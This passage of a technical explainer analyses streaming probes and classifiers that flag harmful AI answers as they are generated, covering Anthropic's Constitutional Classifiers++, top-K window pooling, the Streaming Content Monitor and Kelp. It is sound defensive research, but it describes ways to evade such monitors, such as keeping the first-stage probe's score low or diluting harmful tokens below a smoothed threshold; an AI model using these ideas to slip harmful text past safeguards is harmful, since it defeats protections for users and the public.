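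None of the Gemini tests covers the model's own output. The rolling window can give a result at any token, and its formula would work on answers as well as prompts. But Kramár and colleagues did not try to flag an answer partway through, so they did not measure how many tokens of harmful text a user would receive before the probe flagged it.

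## Checking every token of an answer: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a system they had built in which a linear probe produces a new score at every token while Claude writes its answer. Google's Gemini probes judged only the prompt. The Anthropic system is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier checks the conversation, and the service can stop the answer partway through.

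The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of tests on real traffic. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Neither figure measures how much of a harmful answer a user would receive before the system flagged it.

### Judging the answer in the light of the prompt

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used separate language models to read the prompt and the answer. Some harmful requests are recognisable only once the model starts to respond, and some harmful answers look innocent without the request. Attackers learned to exploit this separation.

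Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, a language model that reads the prompt and the answer so far. In tests with human attackers, this cut the rate of serious weaknesses from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, but it needed 50% more computation than the pair.

A probe can check the whole exchange without most of that computation. The activation at any token of the answer already depends on the prompt and everything the model has written since, so the probe doesn't have to process the prompt again. A probe can also give its result sooner, because it can compute its score as the main model generates, while a separate classifier has to wait for each new token and then run it through its own layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out this advantage in 2025.

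### A score from every layer

Most of the probes described so far read one layer. This one reads all of them. For each token $t$, the software joins the activations from every layer into one long vector $\psi_t$, and the probe computes a single score from it:

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Training sets the probe's weights $W$ and constant $b$. When the probe read all the layers, the attack success rate, the share of harmful exchanges that got past the probe, was about 1.4%. The rate rose as the researchers removed layers.

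Even when it reads all layers, the probe needs only an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small external classifier. The estimate is for a model that the researchers count as having 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. Joining the layers gives a vector of 188,416 numbers, and the probe does one multiplication and one addition for each. The external classifier therefore does about 21,000 times as much work. The gap is wider on long exchanges, because this comparison leaves out the part of a language model's work that grows with the length of the text.

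Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the researchers smoothed them. During training they used the mean over the 16 most recent tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

After training, Anthropic replaced this sliding mean with an exponential moving average, which needs less storage. They did not try training with the exponential average because the sliding mean worked well and was easy to program.

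### Learning from labels that cover the whole exchange

A streaming probe has to judge incomplete text, but its training labels describe complete exchanges and don't mark the token at which a harmful answer became harmful. A classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 produced these labels by giving each exchange a probability of being harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain the difficulty with two exchanges that share the same harmless opening. Exchange A then turns harmful, so its label is 1. Exchange B stays harmless, so its label is 0. Because an activation depends only on earlier text, the probe sees identical activations throughout the opening and has to give identical scores. If $q$ is the probability of harm that it assigns to a position in the opening, the ordinary training loss from the two exchanges together is

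$$-\log q - \log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.5$. Ordinary training therefore teaches the probe that a perfectly harmless opening is 50% likely to be harmful. As a forecast of how the exchange will end, that is correct. As a judgement of what the model has written so far, it is wrong, and a monitor that acted on it would interrupt harmless answers.

The researchers' solution was to give some positions more weight than others in the loss. With $y$ for the exchange's label, $n$ for its number of tokens and $\ell$ for the ordinary loss at one position, the new loss is

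$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=16}^{n} w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=16}^{n} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

The sum starts at the sixteenth token because earlier positions don't have a full window. The temperature $\tau$ was 1 in the main experiments. A position's weight increases with its score and is almost zero when the score is low.

In a made-up example of this effect, each exchange has 100 scored positions, and the first 50 are the shared opening. Partway through training, the probe scores the opening at −4, the harmful part of A at +4, and the rest of B at −4. In A, each harmful position has about 3,000 times the weight of a position in the opening, so the whole opening gets 0.03% of the weight. In B, all the scores are equal, so the opening gets half the weight. If the weights are held fixed, training on B pushes the opening's scores down about 27 times as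 hard as training on A pushes them up.

The same weighting penalises false alarms heavily. If one position in B rose to +4 while the other 99 stayed at −4, that position would get 97% of the weight, compared with 1% in a plain average. This suits a streaming monitor, where a single alarm blocks everything that follows. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work as well, because it would penalise the probe for correctly giving A's opening a strongly negative score.

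But the weights depend on the probe's own scores. If the probe gives every position in a harmful exchange the same low score, all the weights are equal, and training raises the scores of the harmless opening along with those of the harmful part. The weighting corrects this only as the probe begins to distinguish the two.

Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the softmax only during training, to weight individual errors. McKenzie and colleagues used one to pool the scores of a finished conversation into a single decision.

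In tests, probes trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The researchers also tried training on the highest probability the probe had reached so far. This resembles how a streaming monitor works, since one high score is enough to stop an answer, but it corrects only the highest-scoring position at each step, which can make training difficult. It did worse than the softmax weighting, as did a version that introduced the maximum gradually.

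A window of about 16 tokens gave the lowest attack success rate, and much shorter or much longer windows gave worse results. The researchers chose this length based on how many attacks the probe caught at any point in the exchange, so a different length might be best for catching attacks early.

### What smoothing costs in tokens

Smoothing delays the alarm, by an amount that depends on both the average and the threshold. Suppose harmless text has been scoring −2, then harm begins and every token from there on scores +4. After $k$ harmful tokens, for $k$ up to 16, the 16-token mean is

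$$\frac{4k - 2(16-k)}{16} = \frac{6k - 32}{16}$$

and an EMA with weight $\alpha$, having settled at −2 beforehand, is

$$4 - 6(1-\alpha)^k$$

The table gives the number of harmful tokens before each average reaches the alarm threshold.

| Smoothing rule | Threshold 0 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| EMA, weight 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| EMA, weight 0.1 | 4 | 18 | 39 |

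The EMA with weight 0.1 triggers the alarm before the sliding mean when the threshold is 0, but after it when the threshold is 3. The sliding mean rises by the same amount with each token and reaches +4 after 16 tokens. The EMA closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to +4 with each token, so it rises quickly at first and then slows down. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms can therefore add a long delay, even with the same type of average.

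Published probes have used different EMA weights. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 0.5, as did Kramár and colleagues for the EMA probe they tested on Gemini. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which built on Anthropic's probe, used 0.1. The 0.1 weight is closer to the 16-token mean used in training, in which scores are 7.5 tokens old on average. The average age is 9 tokens for an EMA with weight 0.1 and one token for weight 0.5.

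The faster average is also easier to trigger by accident. If one harmless token scores +10 among neighbours that score −2, the EMA with weight 0.5 jumps to +4 and crosses a threshold of 3. The EMA with weight 0.1 reaches only −0.8, and the 16-token mean reaches only −1.25.

At 50 tokens a second, even a delay of 39 tokens lasts less than 0.8 seconds. But the example assumes that the raw score jumps at the first harmful token. In a real answer, the score might rise gradually, or only after several sentences, and that lag could easily be longer than any delay smoothing adds. Measuring the lag requires test answers in which someone has marked where the harm begins.

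### Catching an attack at some point

The offline tests used about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had tried to get CBRN information out of a model. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. A language model graded the answers against a rubric, and further filters removed refusals. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

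At that threshold, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a strong result for a method that uses so little computation. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. He, Sel and colleagues report that isolated technical terms still set off false alarms, even though the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text.

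These results are hard to use as evidence about timing because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even a few tokens before the end. The grader judged the complete answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

Training on whole-exchange labels leaves the same gap in other work. *TRACE* (2026), which describes another streaming detector, had no labels for where harmful content begins, and it cautions that the detector's risk score may cross the threshold at a different token. Some studies do measure timeliness. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) cites "timely detection rates" for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of streaming classifiers, and on one data set the smallest version had the highest rate and the largest had the lowest. If that pattern is common, the monitors that eventually catch the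 most attacks may not be the best at stopping harm in time.

The researchers also truncated the offline exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. On Google's far longer prompts, an EMA probe had raised many false alarms. Anthropic's probe might do better at that length, because the smoothing and weighted loss used to train it both discourage isolated high scores, but these tests can't show whether it does.

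### When the probe is unsure

The probe on its own would refuse too many harmless scientific questions, so in the production system it only decides which exchanges deserve a closer look. Below the threshold, the answer continues. Above it, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

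If a biology student's question scores +3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier, the combined score is −0.6. With a threshold of 0, that score is too low to stop the answer, so it would continue.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is worthwhile because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Across the attack exchanges, their scores agreed less closely than the two external classifiers' scores did. In the offline tests, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. The researchers picked the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did almost as well.

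Because an escalation isn't a refusal, the probe can have a lower threshold and raise more false alarms without frustrating users. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, gives this as a reason for the design. A lower threshold should also make the first alarm earlier. In the example above, lowering it from 3 to 0 cuts the delay of the slower EMA from 18 tokens to 4. Some of that gain may be lost because the second classifier takes time to run and may need more of the answer to detect the harm.

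This cascade is vulnerable to attacks that keep the probe's score low, because they never reach the second classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in 2025 that an attacker might need to fool only the weaker of two stages, and they had not tested their own probes against anyone trying to do so. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. That is plausible, but people needed to test it by attacking the complete system.

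### A month of real traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a new system normally processes real traffic without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

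The researchers compared four systems. They measured each system's compute relative to their version of the original pair of classifiers, and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per thousand attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
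| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two external exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The often-quoted reduction in compute of roughly 40 times compares the last system with the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction is about eight times relative to the cascade of two external classifiers. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic could alone account for a factor of about 18, if escalated exchanges are of ordinary length. The rest presumably comes from a second classifier that uses less compute than the single exchange classifier.

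According to Anthropic's shorter account, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation of running Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since the original classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. All of these figures measure computation. Waiting time would matter more to a user whose answer pauses for a second check.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published for the first Constitutional Classifiers to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the researchers' own version of that system, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Both systems built only from external exchange classifiers refused fewer queries than the one with the probe. So the probe did not reduce refusals, and its main benefits were less computation and possibly better resistance to attack.

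The 0.05% also counts every flagged query, including any real attacks, so the share of harmless queries refused could be somewhat lower. The overall rate doesn't show whether long conversations, which have many more chances for a false alarm, were refused more often than short ones.

### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

To test resistance to attack, Anthropic gave outside attackers access to the protected model and a set of eight forbidden questions. The attackers could earn up to $35,000 for finding a method that made the model answer all eight in detail. A language model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high. The researchers called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

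Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no method that worked on all eight questions. This was a much harder test than the 2025 probes had faced, because those probes were tested only against attacks designed for other systems. Using the probe as the first check doesn't seem to have made the system easy to break.

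It is less certain that this system resists attacks better than its predecessors, because a rate based on a single discovery is very imprecise. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the rate of the original pair of classifiers, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, since an attacker usually makes many small changes to the same idea.

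For the two later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, and gave attackers sample questions with the grading rubrics. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may be unfair to the later systems. Anthropic estimated the hours from server logs. Its count of attempts excluded participants if the classifiers refused 5% or fewer of their queries, because they might have been using their access for something else.

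This test could have penalised late alarms, since an attacker who received most of an answer before the cut-off would have something useful. But the results don't separate attacks the system stopped early from those it stopped near the end.

Some attacks during development succeeded because of bugs in the surrounding software, not because the classifiers were inaccurate, so the team concluded that it had to test the whole system from end to end. Google had found it burdensome to store activations for long prompts when training probes. Anthropic's team instead recomputed the activations during training, which took less time than moving them in and out of storage and let the researchers test several probes on the same activations at once.

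### More caution on later models

The refusal rate of 0.05% reflects a threshold that Anthropic chose, and the company has since made a different choice for cybersecurity misuse. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time to block malware development and similar activity. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more borderline requests than on earlier models, including many harmless ones it would prefer to allow. It expected the classifiers to miss fewer dangerous requests as a result.

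Anthropic has also added a check that runs just after each answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service appends a short instruction to the conversation and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether it involved a harmful request. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's answer, so a 1% false positive rate is easier to accept here than in a system that blocks conversations. The drawback is that the user already has the answer when the assessment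 arrives.

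## Requiring several windows to agree before raising an alarm

Anthropic's streaming probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. In April 2026, He et al. proposed a training method to reduce these false alarms. In one of their examples, a novelist asks for names for a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with Anthropic's method classified the request as harmful, apparently because of that one word.

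Harmless expert discussion of biology and chemistry contains many of the same terms as requests for weapons. If training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, a probe can do well by learning these terms rather than the user's intent. Similarly, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Losing that evidence alone would have lowered AUROC to about 0.5, so these probes were ranking most harmless prompts above harmful ones.

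### Averaging the eight highest windows

The new method starts with the same 16-token sliding means as Anthropic's probe, written $\bar z_t$ for the window ending at token $t$. During training, it averages the $K = 8$ highest means in each exchange:

$$z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of positions with the $K$ highest means. The ordinary classification loss compares this average with the exchange's label. The loss is low only if the probe gives several windows high scores in a harmful exchange and gives even the eight highest-scoring windows low scores in a harmless one.

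Most of the harmless text in a long harmful exchange falls outside those eight windows, so training doesn't push its scores up. But early in training, the highest-scoring windows may score high only by chance. *SingProbe Technical Report* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's softmax weighting, and its own training method weights all tokens about equally until their scores begin to differ.

The formula also allows the eight windows to overlap, so they are less independent than they sound. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. A single token appears in 16 windows, so if one token scores +30 among neighbours at −2, all 16 have a mean of 0. The average of the top eight is then 0, the same as the highest window's mean. The rule therefore doesn't discount an isolated spike any more than the 16-token mean already does. Choosing windows that don't overlap would discount it more, but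 He and colleagues don't report testing that version.

### Penalising uneven scores in harmless exchanges

The second part of the method is a penalty on the variance of the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2), \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t p_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}$$

The complete loss, with $y = 1$ for a harmful exchange and $y = 0$ for a harmless one, is

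$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}K} + 0.01\,(1-y)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}$$

The factor $(1-y)$ removes the penalty from harmful exchanges, where uneven scores are often correct. Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 windows, with ten at +4 and the rest at −4. The probe has classified it correctly, so the classification loss is about 0.018. Without the factor, the variance penalty would be about 0.158 after being multiplied by 0.01. Training could reduce the total loss by lowering the scores of the harmful passage and raising those of the harmless text. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the ten high windows are mistakes, and lowering them reduces both terms.

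He and colleagues add that evidence of harm may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. They also say the penalty encourages neighbouring tokens to agree, but the formula doesn't depend on the order of the windows, so ten high windows in a row get the same penalty as ten scattered through the exchange.

### How much the changes helped

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For biology, one test set combined about 7,000 attack exchanges from Anthropic's earlier work with 11,000 harmless chatbot conversations, and another contained in-house biology conversations, both attacks and harmless ones. For chemistry, they used 895 attacks and several sets of harmless questions, many from exams. A third group of test sets covered general high-stakes conversations.

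They compared the method with mean, softmax and attention probes, which all need the complete exchange. They also compared it with two streaming probes, Anthropic's sliding-mean probe and Google's rolling attention window, and fine-tuned language models as classifiers.

Their main measure is *log-space AUROC*, roughly the average share of harmful exchanges caught as the false positive rate varies from 0.1% to 10%, with each factor of ten counting equally. The table gives it as a percentage, first for Anthropic's training method and then with the two changes added.

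| Training method | Biology, Llama | Biology, Qwen3 | Biology, Gemma 2 | Chemistry, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen3 | Chemistry, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Eight highest windows and variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

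Most of the improvement came from the pooling rule. In chemistry, the penalty added less than one point, which for Llama was well within the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well as harmless ones gave worse results than applying it to harmless ones alone in all nine combinations of pooling rule and model, and worse results than no penalty in five of them. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen.

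He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in true positives over strong streaming baselines at a 1% false positive rate. It is unclear whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The 16.80% gain they report alongside it is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15, so the 35.55% may be in points too. If a baseline caught 40 of every 100 harmful exchanges, a relative gain of 35.55% would raise that to 54, while a gain of 35.55 points would raise it to about 76.

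The in-house biology conversations account for most of the improvement in biology. For Qwen3, log-space AUROC rose by about 32 points on those conversations and 7 on the set with Anthropic's attacks. Google's rolling window did especially badly on the in-house set, scoring 19.58% with Llama compared with 68.29% for the new method. But isolated spikes can't be the only problem, because the mean probe, which a few tokens can hardly dominate, scored just 26.12% on the same set with Gemma. Expert conversations may contain so many technical terms that their average score is also high.

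A more direct test used 448 harmless prompts that put sensitive biological terms into contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts. The new method beat Anthropic's by 1.53 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, but ranked second overall on both models. It still failed on conversations about a game in which players spread a virus. He et al. acknowledge that long professional discussions also remain difficult.

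They argue that training data can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had already included plenty of harmless scientific text. But harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones may work better than harmless text in general. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in the tool outputs an agent reads. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, with no other changes, cut false alarms on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16% in applications the probes had seen during training. The chemistry training data used by He and colleagues already paired harmful and harmless questions on related topics, and the new pooling rule gained only one or two points there. Better data may therefore provide some of the same benefit as the rule, but the two domains differ in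 too many other ways to be sure.

In chemistry, where the probe reads the model also mattered more than the pooling rule. Each layer has an attention step and a small neural network, which both add their outputs to a running vector. Most probes read this vector, but reading the small network's output directly improved log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points.

### Less benefit in short exchanges

Streaming probes did less well on general high-stakes conversations. These averaged about 300 tokens, while the biological and chemical exchanges averaged about 3,000. Averaged over the six general test sets, the new method's log-space AUROC was 2.4 to 4.4 points below that of the attention probe, which reads the complete exchange. (The paper's main text gives the largest gap to the strongest baseline as 1.4 points, which doesn't match its detailed results.) A fine-tuned classifier did better still on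 Llama, at 74.00% compared with 66.50%. But the new method had the highest average ordinary AUROC on all three models, so its weakness was at low false positive rates.

He and colleagues suggest two causes. The general data sets use loose definitions that no expert validated, and short conversations may not give a streaming probe enough sustained evidence of intent. They didn't test either explanation. Shortening the long exchanges to 300 tokens while keeping the harmful passage would help separate the effect of length from the effects of subject and labelling. A lack of windows can't be the reason, since 300 tokens contain 285 overlapping windows.

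Differences in text length could also have inflated the chemical results. Exam questions are usually much shorter than attack exchanges, and rules based on the highest scores tend to give longer texts higher scores. On a standard evaluation of prompt-injection probes, Kale and Vishwanath found that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

### What agreement could cost in time

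He et al. judged whole exchanges and did not measure detection delay, so any conclusion about delay is an inference from how the method works.

The running probe raises an alarm when an exponential moving average with a weight of 0.1 crosses a threshold. It doesn't wait for eight high windows, because the eight-window average is used only in training. According to the method section, the moving average is computed from the 16-token means, which smooths the scores twice, but according to an appendix, it is computed from the raw token scores.

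In the earlier example, where token scores jump from −2 to +4 when harm begins, smoothing twice would trigger the alarm after 12 harmful tokens with a threshold of 0 and after 26 with a threshold of 3, compared with 4 and 18 for smoothing once. At 50 tokens a second, the extra eight tokens take 0.16 seconds. Of the four weights tested, from 0.1 to 0.7, the smallest gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone favored the average that responds most slowly.

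A slow average could also help an attacker who breaks up the harmful text. If ten tokens scoring +4 alternated with ten scoring −2, an average of the raw scores would stay below 2.5 and never reach a threshold of 3. He and colleagues mention this kind of dilution as a possible attack but didn't test their probe against attackers who knew how it worked.

But if the method reduces false alarms, a developer can lower the threshold and recover some of the lost time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) found a similar benefit when detecting the start of false statements, where adding up evidence over successive tokens cut the average delay from 17.9 tokens to 13.4 at the same false alarm rate. Penalising the variance of scores on correct text barely reduced the delay, from 55.4 tokens to 54.9 on a separate measure that also counted missed cases. Itkin's detectors used features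 of the text and the model's output probabilities, not activations, so these results only suggest what might happen with a probe.

Better detection over a whole answer doesn't guarantee better timing. *SingProbe Technical Report* compared training methods on answers with labels for where harm begins. One method, Kelp, had a higher AUROC than a reproduction of Anthropic's method for complete answers (0.991 vs. 0.988) but a lower one for individual tokens (0.919 vs. 0.948). Top-eight training could have the same weakness, because its loss rewards high scores anywhere in a harmful exchange, including near the end.

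A developer can also require agreement while the monitor is running. The streaming classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. This rule delays the flag by one token if the classifier recognises the harm immediately, but a sensitive term that spans two tokens could still set off a false alarm.

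## Stopping a streamed answer once harmful text begins

A service that streams an answer can cut it off partway, but this helps only if the alarm comes before the harmful part reaches the reader. Researchers have built three detectors to catch harmful text in time: the Streaming Content Monitor (June 2025), Kelp (October 2025) and TRACE (October 2026). The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate language model that reads the text of the conversation. Kelp and TRACE read activations from the model that writes the answer.

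In tests, all three usually raised the alarm well before a harmful answer ended. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and TRACE's median alarm came between 8% and 28% of the way through in tests on one model. None of the three studies compared its alarms with the point at which each answer became harmful, so an alarm 18% of the way through could be late, well timed or premature.

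### Counting harmful words in the text

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor and FineHarm, a training data set that marks which parts of an answer are harmful. FineHarm has about 29,000 prompts with answers, many of them from a version of Llama 3.1 without the usual safety training. A language model split each answer into sentences and labeled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Software then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. An ordinary word such as "email" therefore counts as harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's account.

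The researchers preferred this method to two others after inspecting the labels and comparing monitors trained on them. They compared how well the monitors classified whole answers, which doesn't show that the harmful labels begin in the right place.

The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, retrained to score each token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes it as a probe on hidden states, or activations, but these are the monitor's own activations, not those of the model it checks.

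Training uses the word labels, a label for the whole answer, and a term that keeps the two consistent. If $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the monitor's probability that the whole answer is harmful and $c_t$ is its probability for token $t$, training tries to increase

$$P = 1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\,\max_t c_t$$

Suppose the monitor gives the whole answer a 0.9 probability of being harmful but gives no token more than 0.2. Then $P$ is 0.28. If one token's probability rises to 0.9, $P$ becomes 0.91. The term therefore pushes the monitor to give a high probability to at least one token in any answer it scores as harmful.

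Training on partial answers greatly reduced false alarms. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier trained only on complete answers flagged 37% of harmless answers when it was run on every partial answer, even though it needed ten high-scoring tokens to raise an alarm. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size, which was trained on partial answers, flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and caught 97.2% of harmful ones.

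The monitor stops the answer at the fourth token that scores above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. The four tokens can be far apart, and the count never goes down, so a long harmless answer can collect enough false flags to be stopped. If each harmless token independently had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of wrongly stopping the answer would be about 0.006% at 200 tokens and 14% at 2,000. FineHarm is an easy test of this weakness because its harmless answers average only about 216 words, compared with about 416 for its harmful ones.

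The monitor runs alongside the main model. The 7-billion-parameter version took about 1.22 milliseconds to check a token, while a generator of that size took 1.25 milliseconds to write one, so the check delays the reader by only about one token. The bigger drawback is the added computation, since the service has to run a second language model for the whole answer.

### Kelp's memory and its assumption about answers

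The detector in *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has 20 million parameters and reads activations from a middle layer. It learns from a single label for each answer, with no word labels. *Kelp* comes from a different group than the Streaming Content Monitor.

Kelp keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates at every token. In simplified form, each number $m$ changes as follows:

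$$m_t = (1-z_t)\,m_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat m_t$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a proposed new value, which depends on the latest activation and the old memory, and $z_t$ is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the formula for an exponential moving average, except that Kelp computes a new weight for every token, so it can react at once to strong evidence and slowly to weak evidence. The memory starts as a summary of the prompt. A linear formula uses the memory to classify each token, and the answer stops as soon as one token is classified as harmful.

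With one label per answer, the simplest training method would be to correct only the judgement at the last token. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that this would encourage late alarms and leave every earlier judgement unconstrained. They therefore assume that answers usually start harmless and, if they turn harmful, stay that way. Training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. Two further penalties act on the tokens in between. With $r_t$ for the harm score at token $t$ of an $n$-token answer, they are

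$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|r_t-r_{t-1}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\max(0,\;r_{t-1}-r_t)$$

The first discourages changes in either direction, and the second discourages falls. (In the paper's printed formula for the second penalty, the two scores are the other way round, which would discourage rises if the scores measure harm. The version here follows the paper's description.)

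The researchers tested the memory and the training method separately on answers that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave to prompts from WildGuard, a public data set on AI safety. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Design | F1, judging at the last token | F1, stopping at any flagged token |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on one activation | 0.241 | 0.498 |
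| With memory | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| With the harmless-then-harmful training | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| With both (Kelp) | 0.846 | 0.833 |

The second row shows that judging a streaming monitor by its final verdict can be misleading. With memory alone, the detector did almost as well as Kelp at the last token, but much worse when any token could stop the answer. The training method fixed this, but only when combined with the memory.

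### Where the first harmful word appears

To check their assumption, Li, Wu and colleagues asked another language model, Kimi-K2, to find the first harmful word in each answer. They sorted the positions into five ranges: tokens 1–10, 11–50, 51–100, 101–1,000, and anything later. The first harmful word was in the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of the answers, and in the later ranges in most of them.

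This justifies treating the first ten tokens as harmless, because the label would be wrong for only about one answer in eighty. It is weaker evidence for a long harmless opening, because ten tokens are only seven or eight words, barely enough to agree to a request and introduce a list of instructions. In FineHarm, harmful words are spread roughly evenly from the beginning of answers to the end. The two findings are compatible, because ten tokens make up only 2% of a 500-token answer.

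The position of the first harmful word doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is harmful. In one FineHarm example, a user asks for sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email and a breakfast recipe, and the model supplies all four. Kelp's training method would label the end of the recipe as harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content can be brief and mid-answer, and that answers often end with safe remarks, so they fix the labels of only a few tokens at each end and use mild penalties for the rest. Accuracy on S-Eval, a second set of prompts, rose as they increased the number of fixed tokens at each end from one to six, but fell when the number became too large. They suspect that long fixed stretches hide real spikes and spread wrong labels.

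The omelette label is wrong if the score rates only the recipe, which is harmless, but right if it rates the whole answer, which has already included harm and which a service would want to have stopped. The abstract of *PlugGuard*, a later version of the same work, adopts the second meaning and presents the training method as a way to match a "strict stop-if-harmful policy". With that meaning, the method makes sense even if a harmful answer later turns harmless.

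### Adding up risk in TRACE

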